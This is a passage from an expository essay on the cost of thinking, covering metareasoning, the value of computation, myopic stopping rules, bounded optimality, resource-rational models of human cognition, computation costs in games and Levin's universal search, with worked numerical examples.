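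The person doesn't have to work with the description, since only the economist uses it. Even so, in the model the person has an opinion of every option in the final set, including procedures they have never thought of. The economist could leave those procedures out, on the grounds that nobody can choose what has never occurred to them, but the set would then no longer contain every way of deciding.

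Thorstad also objects to using the limit as a standard of rationality. If the best option in the final set is to go with a hunch, then whatever the hunch leads to is also rational by this standard, however poor the reasoning behind it. He prefers to judge acting and deliberating separately. This objection matters little to an economist who only wants to predict whether someone will take the $100, but it matters more to someone who hopes to learn from the model whether paying for the test would be sensible.

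## Metareasoning: estimating whether the next computation is worth its cost

A person can decide whether a test is worth doing without listing every way of deciding. A rough estimate of how much the test will improve the decision may be enough, if the estimate is easy to make. In 1971 the British statistician I. J. Good based a standard of rationality on this idea. A person with what he called type I rationality maximises expected utility as if deliberation had no cost, while a person with type II rationality takes that cost into account. A chess player with ten seconds left who plays the first decent move may meet the type II standard without meeting the type I standard.

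Researchers now use the term "metareasoning" for reasoning about which computations to perform and when to stop. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea to 1968, when Good suggested that a chess program could choose which lines of play to examine by how much each was likely to improve its move. James Matheson published the same idea in a general form that year.

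Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, applied metareasoning to medicine. In his example, a control system in an intensive-care unit must decide whether to start a costly treatment for a patient who is struggling to breathe. It estimates the probability of the condition by random simulation, and the estimate becomes more precise the longer it runs. Because delay can harm the patient, the net value of the answer rises at first, peaks and then falls, and the system should act at the peak. If the patient suddenly gets worse, a cruder method that improves faster at first may be the better choice, and under severe time pressure a stored rule may be better than both. Horvitz's curves of value against time were only illustrative. A working system needs real ones, and he was asking specialist physicians how much they valued speed and precision.

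### From the value of information to the value of computation

Around 1960, statisticians and engineers developed a way to calculate when an experiment is worth running before a decision. Icard (2014), in *The Algorithmic Mind*, shows that their calculation also works for thinking. He starts with a traveller who sees two trains at the station and doesn't know which to take. The timetable is upstairs, and both trains will have left before the traveller gets back, so checking it means catching the next train and arriving late.

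Suppose arriving on time is worth 100, arriving late 60 and missing the appointment 0. If the more likely train is the right one with probability *p*, guessing is worth 100*p*. Looking at the timetable makes the traveller late, so it is worth 60. The traveller should therefore look if *p* is below 0.6. The answer would be the same if the traveller had to spend those minutes working out the timetable from memory.

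In general, suppose that a computation costs *c* and can have various results *r*. Its value, VOC, is

VOC = Σ P(*r*) × max E[U(*a*) | *r*] − max E[U(*a*)] − *c*,

where the sum runs over the results and each maximum runs over the actions *a*. E[U(*a*)] is the expected utility of an action according to the agent's present beliefs, and E[U(*a*) | *r*] is its expected utility once the agent has seen the result *r*. So the first term is what the decision is worth on average if the agent waits for the result, and the second is what it is worth if the agent acts now. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald built a theory of metareasoning around the value of computation in a book they published in 1991.

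For example, a delivery company earns $60 from its usual route. A new route would earn either $90 or $20, with equal odds, and a simulation can show which. Without the simulation, the new route is worth $55 on average, so the company should take the usual route and earn $60. With the simulation, it earns $90 half the time and $60 from the usual route the other half, which averages $75, a gain of $15. If the simulation costs $5, its net value is $10 and the company should run it. If it costs $20, its net value is −$5, so the company should skip it and take the usual route.

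An imperfect simulation can still be worth running. If it gives the right answer 80% of the time, a favourable result raises the new route's expected value to 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 20 = $76, and an unfavourable one lowers it to $34. The company then averages (76 + 60)/2 = $68. The gain falls to $8, which still exceeds the $5 cost.

Now suppose that the new route would earn either $58 or $20. The company is just as unsure as before, but the simulation is worthless because the usual route is better in both cases. Uncertainty is a reason to think further only if the answer could change the decision. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, a summary of part of Russell and Wefald's book, gives two reasons not to compute. One is that the result could not change the decision, and the other is that the gain is worth less than the time it takes.

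The formula also requires the agent's estimates to be consistent with what it expects to find out. The $55 for the new route is the average of $90 and $20. A manager who puts the route at $55 but expects the simulation to raise this to $65, on average, should put it at $65 already. If the estimates are consistent, a free computation can't make the decision worse on average, as Good proved in 1967 for information of any kind. Icard notes an exception in games, where learning something can put a player at a disadvantage if the other players know the player has learned it.

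### Stopping too early

Russell and Wefald's full definition counts the gain from performing a computation and then continuing in the best possible way, minus the cost of everything the agent goes on to compute. To calculate this, an agent would first have to know the value of all the later computations. Russell and Wefald therefore used an approximation called the myopic estimate, which treats the next computation as if it were the last. The estimate is exact for the delivery company, because a single simulation is enough to settle its decision.

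Estimating whether the next computation is worth its cost can go wrong when one computation isn't enough to change the decision. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, describe an emergency manager deciding whether to evacuate a city before a tornado arrives. In their model, failing to evacuate a city that is badly hit costs 20 times as much as evacuating it, say $20 million compared with $1 million. The manager starts with a 10% estimate of the chance of a bad hit and can run simulations of the storm. After *n* simulations, of which *h* show serious damage, the estimate is (0.1 + *h*)/(1 + *n*).

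| Simulations so far | Estimated chance of a bad hit | Expected loss if people stay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | $2 million | Evacuate |
| One, showing no damage | 5% | $1 million | Both equal |
| Two, showing no damage | 3.3% | $0.67 million | Stay |

If the first simulation shows damage, the manager evacuates. If it shows no damage, staying is only as good as evacuating. Either way, the manager can't do better than the $1 million evacuation, so the first simulation on its own is worth nothing. If each simulation costs $50,000, the myopic estimate of the first one's net value is −$50,000, and the manager evacuates without running any.

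Two simulations together are worth much more than they cost. Both will show no damage with probability 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%, and the manager then saves about $333,000 by letting people stay, so the average saving is $285,000. The manager needs the second simulation only if the first shows no damage, so the average cost is $95,000 and the average net gain is $190,000. If the manager had already run the first simulation and it had shown no damage, the same myopic estimate would favor buying the second by a wide margin.

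Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the myopic estimate favours another computation, the best policy also continues. An agent that relies on the estimate may therefore stop too early, but it never continues when it should have stopped. Callaway and colleagues point out that the myopic rule is the best policy if each computation improves the decision by less than the one before. The tornado case doesn't meet this condition because the first simulation doesn't improve the decision and the second improves it a lot.

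Callaway and colleagues also measured how much the myopic rule loses. Their programs chose between two to five options with unknown success rates and could run up to 24 simulated trials before choosing. Averaged over a range of costs, the best policy scored 0.66, on a scale where 1 is certain success at no cost. The myopic rule scored 0.60, and a program that always ran every trial it could scored 0.20. On these small problems, a crude estimate of when to stop gave most of the benefit.

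Hay and colleagues devised a better approximation, which covers any number of future computations but only one option at a time. It came within 1% of the best score in the same test. Callaway and colleagues devised another, using the fact that the benefit of further thinking normally lies between the benefit of one more computation and the benefit of knowing everything, which are both easier to estimate. Their program learned from practice problems how to weigh the two, and reached 99% of the best score.

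An agent that acts many times can also repeat the myopic estimate before each action. Lin, Kolobov and colleagues did this in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* with programs that alternate between planning and moving. A program that stops planning too early can start again after its next move, when its situation may have changed, but the emergency manager cannot correct the same mistake after sending everyone away.

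### Thinking as a series of decisions

Hay and colleagues treat the whole course of deliberation as a single problem, rather than treating each computation as if it were the last. They use a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions. It has a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability of moving from one state to another after each action, and a reward for each move. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

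In a metalevel Markov decision process, the states are the agent's beliefs, or more exactly the results of its computations so far. Each row of the tornado table is one such state. The actions are the computations the agent can run, plus one further action, which is to stop. Each computation brings a reward of −*c* and moves the agent to a new state of belief. On stopping, the agent receives the expected utility of whichever real action now looks best. A policy specifies what to do in every state, and its value is the average of

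(expected utility of the action finally chosen) − *c* × (number of computations).

The best policy automatically accounts for later computations, so it would run the first tornado simulation. Researchers still often set up the problem this way. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025), a paper on how language models could monitor their own reasoning, uses this setup for planning because the value of exploring one branch of a plan depends on which branches the agent explores afterwards.

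Hay and colleagues proved that the best policy's average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by *c*, the cost of one computation. Suppose one bid wins a $1,200 contract half the time, while another wins it either two thirds or one third of the time, with equal odds. The first bid is worth $600 and the second either $800 or $400, so each is worth $600 on average. Someone who knew the second bid's true value would choose the better bid and earn (800 + 600)/2 = $700 on average, so perfect information is worth $100. If each simulation of the second bid costs $1, the best policy runs at most 100 simulations on average.

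A particular run can be longer, however. In this example (from Hay and colleagues, apart from the dollar amounts), one simulated success and one failure return the bidder to the beliefs they started with. If a simulation was worth running at the start, another is worth running now, because the money already spent is gone whatever the bidder does next. The bidder can therefore follow the best policy and still spend more than $100 on a decision that perfect information would improve by only $100.

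Finding the best policy also takes computation, which the formula doesn't subtract. In one of the simplest cases, one option has a known success rate and the other's rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If a simulated trial costs 1% of the prize, Hay and colleagues' results imply that the best policy runs at most 22 trials, which allows 276 combinations of successes and failures. If the cost falls to 0.1%, the limit rises to 247 trials and 30,876 combinations. Reducing the cost per trial to a tenth can therefore make finding the exact best policy take over a hundred times as much work. For planning problems in general, Lin and colleagues found that solving the metalevel problem exactly takes appreciably more computation than solving the original problem.

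### Dividing time between the levels

Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, gave the metalevel a share of the time budget. They write the total time as

*t* = *t*ₑ + *t*ₘ + *t*ₘₘ,

where *t*ₑ is the time spent solving the problem, *t*ₘ is the time spent on planning how to solve it, and *t*ₘₘ is the time it takes to work out the best division between the two. They assume that *t*ₘₘ is a known constant.

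Their simplest case has no planning, and the only question is when to stop an anytime algorithm. After *t* seconds, its answer is worth 1 − e^(−*kt*), which rises quickly at first and then levels off towards 1. Each second of delay costs *c*. The best moment to stop is when another second would add exactly as much as it costs, which happens at

*t* = ln(*k*/*c*)/*k*.

With *k* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.04, the program should run for 9.16 seconds, and the answer has a net value of 0.23. If the penalty for delay doubles, the best time falls to 2.23 seconds and the net value to 0.02. Both values subtract the penalty for the hundredth of a second spent applying the formula.

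Like the time the bicycle seller spent working out a target, this fixed cost affects only whether the analysis was worth doing, not when to stop. If the analysis took more than 5.8 seconds at the lower cost of delay, or more than 0.27 seconds at the higher, the program would do better to act immediately without an answer.

Planning makes the division more interesting, since it can speed up the work that follows. Suppose that a program does one unit of work a second, and that each second of planning raises this speed by a quarter of a unit a second. For a job of *W* units, the program should choose its planning time *t*ₘ to minimise

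*t*ₘ + *W*/(1 + 0.25*t*ₘ).

It should keep planning as long as another second of planning saves more than a second of work.

| Units of work | Planning (seconds) | Solving (seconds) | Total | Total without planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 16 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| 100 | 16 | 20 | 36 | 100 |

The best share of time for planning ranges from zero on the smallest job to 44% on the largest, so a designer who always limits metareasoning to a few per cent of the total would waste a lot of time on large jobs. If working out the best share takes half a second, the largest job still finishes more than a minute sooner than it would without planning, while the smallest takes 4.5 seconds instead of 4, with no benefit.

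### Where the series stops

A regress could arise here too, because Horvitz and Breese's program would also need to choose its method of dividing the time, and decide how long to spend on that choice. Horvitz and Breese stop the regress by using a formula that takes a fixed and very short time, and they count that time. Horvitz had explained in a 1987 footnote that the analysis would never end without limits on metalevel effort, set by experiment or rule of thumb.

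Hacking had defended much the same practice in 1967. In his example, a programmer spends ten minutes with a pencil deciding to use an approximate method, and the program then runs for hours. Hacking thought it sensible to ignore the ten minutes, since people who use probabilities in practice round off their costs by one or two per cent. Icard quotes this and agrees about the programmer, but asks how anyone knows that the cost of deciding is small enough to round off in other cases.

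One way to find out whether such an estimate is worth its own cost is to include that cost in a simulation. Icard simulated eight programs that made decisions by drawing random samples from a model of the world. Seven of them each drew a fixed number of samples, between one and nine. The eighth first consulted a short list of how many samples to draw at each cost per sample: 15 if the cost was very low, one if it was very high, and an intermediate number otherwise. Icard counted this lookup as one extra sample.

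Over 100,000 runs, the eighth program averaged 68.5 points, compared with 67.4 for the best of the others. Without the charge for the lookup it averaged 70.6, so it would have kept its advantage with any charge below 3.2 points, about twice the average charge for a sample. This is a toy problem, but it shows that one level of metareasoning that takes little computation can improve the net result even if the agent never checks whether that level was worthwhile.

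People also seem to adjust how long they think. Russek and colleagues measured thinking times in over 12 million online chess games and found that players took longer in positions where further computation was more useful. The relationship was stronger among better players. Nobody could solve a metalevel Markov decision process before each move, so the players presumably use some simpler guide, such as a feeling that a position is difficult. The result doesn't show how close their thinking times are to optimal.

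All this work leaves some costs out. The formula for the value of a computation omits the effort of estimating that value. Horvitz and Breese added a constant for this effort, and Callaway and colleagues counted it in a simulated tornado emergency, where their program took one to three milliseconds to choose each simulation and the simulations themselves took from 15 minutes to 16 hours. But they didn't count the program's training, which took place beforehand. Icard didn't count the effort of writing the list of prices, and Horvitz's formula has no term for the physicians' time.

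The estimates may also be wrong. Callaway and colleagues assume that the program has an exact model of its own computations, and Horvitz and Breese assume that the rate at which its answers improve is known. A program that overestimates *k* in a difficult case will stop at the wrong time, and the mistake won't be visible in the formula.

In each of these systems, the designer decided that one level was enough. Icard argues that the agent can't always make this decision by consulting the theory. In some situations the theory implies that the agent should not deliberate at all, and consulting the theory is itself deliberation, so an agent that checked would already have made a mistake. In those situations, somebody else must have made the choice, or the agent must have made it earlier or without calculation.

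The effort of designing a metalevel rule is easier to justify if the agent will make many similar decisions. If developing and training the rule costs $1,000 and it saves a cent per decision after its running costs, it pays for itself after 100,000 decisions. It wouldn't be worth developing for a single decision. So a designer has to judge the rule by how well the whole program performs over all the decisions it will face, which is the approach of bounded optimality.

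## Bounded optimality: choosing the program before it runs

An agent that uses metareasoning has to judge, for every decision, which computations are worth the time they take. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, argued that optimising each decision separately is too demanding. The best sequence of computations for one chess move can be harder to find than the move itself. A simple rule that settles for a worse sequence on that move can be justified only by the time it saves across other moves and games. They therefore proposed judging the whole program by how well it performs on a given machine across all the situations it may encounter. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that the machine can run performs better.

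In symbols, the bounded-optimal program is

*l*\* = argmax *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**), over all programs *l* that *M* can run,

where *M* is the machine, **E** is the set of environments the program may face, and "argmax" picks out the program with the highest value *V*. To find *V*, the designer assigns a utility to everything that happens in an environment while *M* runs *l* there, and then averages over the environments according to their probabilities.

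Unlike the U − C of the regress argument, this formula has no separate term for the cost of computation. The world keeps changing while the machine runs, so a program that computes for too long acts too late and gets a lower score. This includes time spent on metareasoning. If a route planner spends two seconds calculating how long to plan, the van leaves two seconds later, and that delay affects the score just as it would if the planner had spent the time on the route itself. The designer only has to ensure that the utilities reflect everything that matters, including the electricity bill.

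Some program is also certain to meet the standard. A chess program that searched every line to the end of the game would choose the right move, but it would lose on time long before it finished. Russell and Subramanian instead considered the programs that fit into a personal computer with eight megabytes of memory. The number of such programs has about 20 million digits but is finite, so at least one of them must score highest under tournament rules, although nobody knows which.

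The best program also depends on the machine. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, gives the example of Rubik's cube. A computer can look up the shortest solution in a huge table and never needs more than 20 moves. People could not memorise that table, so the fastest human solvers use methods that take around 50 moves but fit into a short booklet.

### Which situations count

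The choice of **E** matters a great deal. If **E** contains only Savage's bet on a digit of pi, and the digit is 7, the bounded-optimal program prints "7" without any computation, which doesn't help a bettor who doesn't know the digit.

*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) describes a game with the same feature. A player sees a random odd number of about 100 binary digits and may say whether it is prime. A right answer pays $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and declining to answer pays $1. The time needed to test the number costs $2, so testing earns nothing overall. Always saying "not prime" is right about 97% of the time but loses about $27 on average. The best program for the whole game therefore declines every time, although for any particular prime number the best program says "prime" without examining it and collects $2.

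So bounded optimality is useful as advice only if **E** includes all the cases the designer can't tell apart in advance. Committing to one program for all of them also prevents a series like Mongin's, which depended on the firm choosing a new rule for each wage.

### Sorting letters against a deadline

Russell and Subramanian worked out the best program for some simple agents. Each agent has a set of rules, and each rule takes a known time *t* to recommend an action of average quality *q*. A program is a list of rules that the machine runs in order. When the deadline arrives, the machine acts on the best recommendation it has so far.

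If the designer knows the deadline, the best program is the best single rule that finishes in time. If there is no deadline but each second reduces the decision's value by *c*, the best program is the single rule with the highest *q* − *ct*. A list of several rules can be better only if the deadline is uncertain.

Their practical example is a machine that reads the zip codes on letters and must send each letter to a bin before the next one arrives. Suppose it has three rules, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and read 20%, 50% and 70% of letters correctly (numbers from an abstract example by Russell and Subramanian). The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds. The 5-second rule finishes in time for half of the letters and reads half of those correctly, so it sorts 25% correctly. The table compares the 5-second rule with other programs, first using these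 numbers and then using a more accurate 2-second rule.

| Program | Letters sorted if the 2-second rule reads 20% | If it reads 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 2-second rule | 16% | 24% |
| 5-second rule | 25% | 25% |
| 7-second rule | 21% | 21% |
| 2-second rule, then 5-second rule | 25% | 30% |
| 2-second rule, then 7-second rule | 21% | 28% |

With the original numbers, starting with the 2-second rule brings no benefit. It gives a reading to some letters that would otherwise have none, but it delays the better reading of others, and the two effects cancel exactly. Running the improved rule before the 5-second rule beats using any rule on its own.

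This program never evaluates whether to keep computing, because the designer settled that before the first letter arrived. The machine's only overhead is keeping track of its best answer so far.

Russell and Subramanian also simulated a sorter that could use 40 neural networks. They proved that at least one of the best lists runs its rules in order of quality, which still leaves about a trillion possible lists. Their general method builds the best list out of shorter ones and takes roughly *n*²*L* steps, where *n* is the number of rules and *L* is their total running time. For 40 networks that take from 1 to 40 seconds, that is about 1.3 million steps. At the most productive speed, about six letters a minute, the best list did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as the arrival times became less regular.

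### Optimal up to a constant factor

Few problems are simple enough for such a proof, so Russell and Subramanian also defined a weaker standard. A program *l* is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there is some constant *k* such that

*V*\*(*l*, *kM*, *n*) ≥ *V*\*(*l*′, *M*, *n*)

for every rival program *l*′ and every *n* above some threshold. Here *kM* is the same machine running *k* times as fast, *n* measures how complex an environment is, and *V*\* is the program's score in the worst environment of that complexity. A program passes if a faster machine is all it needs to catch up with the best. It fails if it falls further and further behind as the problems grow. Computer scientists compare ordinary algorithms in much the same way, ignoring constant factors in their running times.

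Under this standard, a single program can handle any pattern of deadlines. It runs the best program for a one-second deadline, then the best ones for two, four and eight seconds, and so on. On a machine four times as fast, it does at least as well as any other program on the original machine.

To see why, suppose the rival has *t* seconds. The shortest deadline in the series that is at least *t* is less than 2*t*. Running every program up to and including the one with that deadline takes less than twice that deadline, so less than 4*t*. The faster machine therefore finishes within *t* seconds.

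With the three letter-reading rules, this universal program runs nothing for the 1-second deadline, the 2-second rule for both the 2-second and 4-second deadlines, and the 7-second rule for the 8-second deadline. These runs would take 11 seconds in total on the ordinary machine, and take 2.75 seconds on the faster one. The list that runs the 2-second and 5-second rules on the ordinary machine takes 7 seconds and reaches a worse answer.

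The universal program still needs a rule for when to stop. It can stop when the next letter arrives, but if each second costs money, someone has to supply a target quality. A sorting office that already knows how its letters arrive can also avoid the expense of the faster machine the universal program needs, by using a list designed for that pattern.

### The same standard for human thinking

Psychologists have replaced the machine in the definition with a brain. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best heuristic *h* for a person in a given situation as the one, among all those the person's brain can carry out, that maximises

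E[*u*(result)] − E[cost of the time and mental resources that *h* uses].

The formula has a separate term for the cost of computation because it covers only one decision, not a whole lifetime, and time spent on that decision can't be used for later ones.

To apply the formula, a researcher describes the problem people are solving, assumes a set of mental operations with a cost for each, derives the best method, and compares it with what people do. If the two don't match, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again. In one line of experiments, people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving and tried to earn as many points per second as possible. They gathered more evidence before answering than the best policy for this task would, whereas earlier research had often concluded that people decide too quickly.

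Solving the formula would be another optimisation, but Lieder and Griffiths say that people never have to do it directly. They believe that evolution, childhood development and learning have already found a good method for most decisions. Critics pointed to cases where people plainly think too much or too little. Lieder and Griffiths replied that getting the balance right every time would require optimal decisions about how to decide, which are even harder to compute than optimal decisions. A resource-rational person will therefore sometimes act on impulse and sometimes overthink, and is judged only on the average.

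This answer makes the theory hard to refute, especially as researchers may also revise the mental costs when a prediction fails. Lieder and Griffiths ask researchers for evidence of any limits they assume. They accept that the method can't prove that people are resource-rational, but defend it as a way to find hypotheses to test. AI safety researchers have also taken up the idea. According to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), one reason is that AI systems have to serve people whose ability to reason is limited and whose preferences may be inconsistent.

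### Whether anyone could find the best program

Leaving the problem to evolution doesn't make it easier. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) describes evolution's task using a set of situations, a set of actions, a score for each action in each situation, and a class of possible minds, each with a running cost. The task is to find a mind whose average score is above some threshold and whose cost is below another.

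They proved that this task is NP-hard for resource-rational minds. This means that an efficient method that worked in every case would also efficiently solve a large family of other problems, including many kinds of scheduling, and computer scientists generally believe that no such method exists. Settling for a mind that is merely good enough does not avoid the difficulty, because the formal task covers those minds too.

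By contrast, a mind that maximises expected utility in the classical way is easy to design. A short program that checks every option is enough, but it may take an astronomically long time to make each decision. The hard work must be done either when the program is designed or while it runs.

Rich and colleagues argue that the same limits apply to random search, and therefore to evolution even if it is a random process of mutation and selection rather than an algorithm looking for an optimum. One objection is that their proof concerns methods that have to succeed in every possible world, whereas evolution had to succeed in only one, and they suspect that our world is "friendly" in that it tends to present solvable tasks. Their result undermines the inference that thinking must be easy to explain because evolution produced it. The result doesn't affect the definition of bounded optimality,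 because a program can be the best one even if nobody could ever find it, but the definition then gives a designer little practical guidance.

### Who pays for the design

The designer's search for *l*\* is itself an optimisation, and *V* does not count the computation it requires. The regress argument therefore applies to designers too, although a designer's single search can serve many decisions.

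An engineer did the work of designing the letter sorter. For people, evolution did much of the equivalent work, which Griffiths compares to pre-training, when a language model learns from a huge body of text before anyone uses it. GPT-3's developers trained it on more than 400 billion tokens, which would take over 5,000 years to speak aloud. They had to do this only once, however many questions people later asked it.

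Software can do some of the engineer's work. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues, 2021) discusses tools that search for a good learning method for a given dataset. Each attempt involves training and testing a model, so the search needs a time limit. One tool saves time by starting with methods that did well on earlier datasets, so the computation done in old searches also helps new ones.

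Let a design cost *D*, save *s* per use and serve for *N* uses. It pays for itself if

*N* × *s* > *D*.

The designer also has to choose how much to spend. Suppose that spending *D* dollars leads to a saving of 2*D*/(*D* + 1,000) cents per use, which rises towards two cents but never gets there. The net gain in dollars is

0.02*N* × *D*/(*D* + 1,000) − *D*,

and the best budget is √(20*N*) − 1,000, or nothing if this is negative.

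| Number of uses | Best design budget | Saving per use | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 or fewer | $0 | none | $0 |
| 200,000 | $1,000 | 1 cent | $1,000 |
| 5,000,000 | $9,000 | 1.8 cents | $81,000 |

Griffiths similarly argues that what people learn is worth more the more often they will use it, so a longer life justifies a longer period of exploration.

The formula leaves out the cost of estimating how quickly the saving grows. But with many uses, a rough estimate is good enough. A designer who expected five million uses and spent only $4,000 would still gain $76,000, about 6% less than the maximum, so it would not be worth spending more than $5,000 to find the right budget.

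### When the environment changes

A design may stop being useful long before the program is retired. Suppose that after each use there is a probability *h* that conditions change and the saving disappears. The program then saves *s* per use for an average of 1/*h* uses, so even with no other limit on its life, it is worth designing only if *s*/*h* is greater than the design cost *D*. If conditions change once in 50,000 uses, a program that saves one cent per use saves $500 on average, which doesn't cover a $1,000 design even if the program stays in service for a million uses.

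A specialised program can also become worse than a less specialised one. Suppose the sorting office speeds up its conveyor belt, so that the next letter arrives at some moment within five seconds instead of ten. The 5-second rule was the best single rule at the old speed, but now it never finishes, so it sorts nothing. The list that starts with the improved 2-second rule still sorts 18% of the letters. The universal program needs no redesign, because it doesn't depend on any particular pattern of deadlines. This could justify the faster machine for an office with unpredictable traffic.

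The designer can also let the program improve with experience. Russell and Subramanian proved that if each learned rule is within ε of the best rule with the same running time, and each estimate of a rule's quality is accurate to within δ, the resulting program scores at most ε + 2δ below the bounded-optimal one. If ε is one percentage point and δ is half a point, the loss is at most two points. The proof assumes that the environment stays the same and that the learning happens outside the agent. If the agent did its own learning on a machine too small for a program that handles everything, it would have to keep rewriting its program as the old one became obsolete.

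Lieder and Griffiths suggest that human memory may suit the environments in which it evolved, where finding one's way and dealing with other people mattered more than remembering ten-digit numbers. They also agree with a commentator that changing environments make deliberation worthwhile, because no inherited heuristic fits a new situation. The best program for a changing world may therefore include a part that estimates the value of computation as it runs. Its designer would accept the overhead because the program scores better with that part.

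### When the other players choose programs too

In all these cases, the environment doesn't respond to the designer's choice, but it does if it contains other people choosing their own programs. Halpern and Pass study games in which each player chooses a machine to play for them, and the payoff depends on both the moves and the complexity of the machines. Complexity can stand for running time, memory or the length of the program. As in ordinary game theory, the players are in a Nash equilibrium if none of them can do better by switching to another machine while the others keep theirs.

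Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has one equilibrium, in which both players choose each move with probability one third. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and each player's payoff is reduced by 1 for using a machine that always makes the same move or by 2 for using one that randomises. Before these deductions, some fixed move does at least as well against any opponent as any random mixture, because the mixture's expected payoff is an average of the fixed moves' payoffs. The fixed move also has the smaller deduction, so neither player randomises in equilibrium. But if one player always chooses rock, the other should choose paper, the first should then switch to scissors, and so on, so this game has no equilibrium.

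The equilibrium disappears even if the first 10,000 steps of computation are free. A machine that tosses fair coins can't produce probabilities of exactly one third in a limited number of steps, because *T* tosses have 2*ᵀ* equally likely outcomes and 2*ᵀ* isn't divisible by three. This hardly matters in practice, because a machine can toss two coins, assign a different move to each of three outcomes and toss again if it gets the fourth. The chance that it still has no move after 10,000 tosses is less than one in 10³⁰⁰⁰, so an opponent gains almost nothing by exploiting the difference. The problem is more serious when there is a direct charge for randomising, because the saving of 1 is then as large as the prize. Halpern and Pass also proved that if randomising is free, an equilibrium exists under fairly mild conditions, such as a finite stock of machines to randomise over.

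Charging for computation can also make cooperation an equilibrium where standard theory rules it out. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each earn 3 if both cooperate and −3 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other −5. If they play a known number of rounds, standard theory predicts that they will defect throughout, although people often cooperate. One cooperative strategy, tit for tat, begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move. The best reply to it is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which earns 2 more than cooperating throughout. But this requires keeping count of the rounds, which takes memory.

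Suppose each round counts for 10% less than the one before. In a game of 50 rounds, the gain from defecting at the end is then worth only about 0.01 at the start, so any charge for memory above that makes tit for tat an equilibrium. In a game of ten rounds, the charge would have to exceed about 0.7.

Halpern and Pass don't charge the players for working out which machine is best, because they assume that the players know this from experience or analysis. Their framework allows a charge for switching to a new machine, but they acknowledge that a large enough charge would make any strategy an equilibrium. An explanation that relies on such a charge therefore needs separate evidence that the cost is real. To test for a memory cost, they suggest showing the players a counter with the number of rounds left. If the players then behave differently, keeping count probably had a cost for them.

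## Search and learning procedures with a guaranteed limit on overhead

A designer who can't find the best program can still limit the loss from not knowing it. For example, the universal program for sorting letters, when run on a machine four times as fast, matched any program built for one particular deadline. The mathematician Leonid Levin had already published a more general method in 1973. It doesn't require knowing in advance which program suits a problem, and it takes at most a fixed multiple of the time that the best program would have taken to solve it. Schmidhuber notes that Levin credited Adleman with similar ideas.

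### Levin's universal search

The method works for problems whose answers are hard to find but quick to check. Finding the two prime factors of a large number is an example, because multiplying them shows at once whether they are right. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes how the method runs all possible programs side by side. A program that is *l* bits long gets a share 2⁻ˡ of the machine's time, so each extra bit halves the share. The search checks each answer a program produces and stops at the first correct one.

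The shares must not add up to more than one. If every string of bits counted as a program, the 1,024 ten-bit programs alone would take up the whole machine. Programmers avoid this with a code in which no program is the beginning of another.

Suppose some 10-bit program would find the factors and check them in one second. It gets 1/1,024 of the machine, so the search ends after at most 1,024 seconds, or about 17 minutes. It may end sooner if another program succeeds first. In general,

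search time ≤ 2ˡ × (running time + checking time)

for every program that solves the problem, and nobody has to know which programs those are.

| Length of the program | Factor | Longest search if the program needs one second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | about 1,000 | 17 minutes |
| 20 bits | about 1 million | 12 days |
| 30 bits | about 1 billion | 34 years |

An ordinary computer can't run infinitely many programs at once, so it works in phases of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on. It divides each phase among the programs in the same shares and starts every program afresh. The 10-bit program gets its full second in the phase that lasts 1,024 seconds, and by the end of that phase the search has run for 2,047 seconds. A program that needs slightly more than a second finishes only in the next phase, so working in phases can make the limit up to four times as high.

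In the 17-minute search, the program that succeeds runs for one second and the other 1,023 seconds are overhead. The overhead is limited only in the sense that its ratio to the successful program's running time doesn't grow with the problem. If the same program takes an hour on a larger number, the search takes at most 1,024 hours, or 43 days. Asymptotic bounded optimality likewise ignores constant factors, and in this search they can be enormous. Schmidhuber puts the typical factor far above 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which is the factor for a program of about 3,322 bits, or 415 characters of text. Hutter reports that people have nevertheless applied Levin search successfully, with care.

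The rule for dividing the time is also a choice. Under Levin's rule, a 20-bit program beats a 10-bit one only if it is more than 1,024 times as fast. Sun, Glasmachers and colleagues point out in *Frontier Search* that a user may have good reason to favour short programs over fast ones much more or much less strongly than this. They devised a search that allows other trade-offs. But if a user had to find the best trade-off for each problem, that would take computation too, and the regress would start again.

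One simple schedule limits the loss from choosing badly, without optimising anything at any level. It puts all programs in a numbered list and runs them one step at a time in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4 and so on. Program 1 gets every second step, program 2 every fourth and program 10 one step in 1,024. Hutter observes that better search methods are also programs, so they are in the list too. If the best of them is number *k*, the simple schedule is slower than that method by a factor of at most about 2ᵏ, whatever the problem.

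### Replacing checks with proofs

Levin search doesn't help when checking an answer takes as long as finding it. Hutter gives the example of multiplying two large matrices (tables of numbers), for which he knew of no exact check faster than the multiplication itself. Hutter's algorithm searches for proofs that a program is correct instead of checking its answers. The user defines the problem by supplying one correct program, which can be slow.

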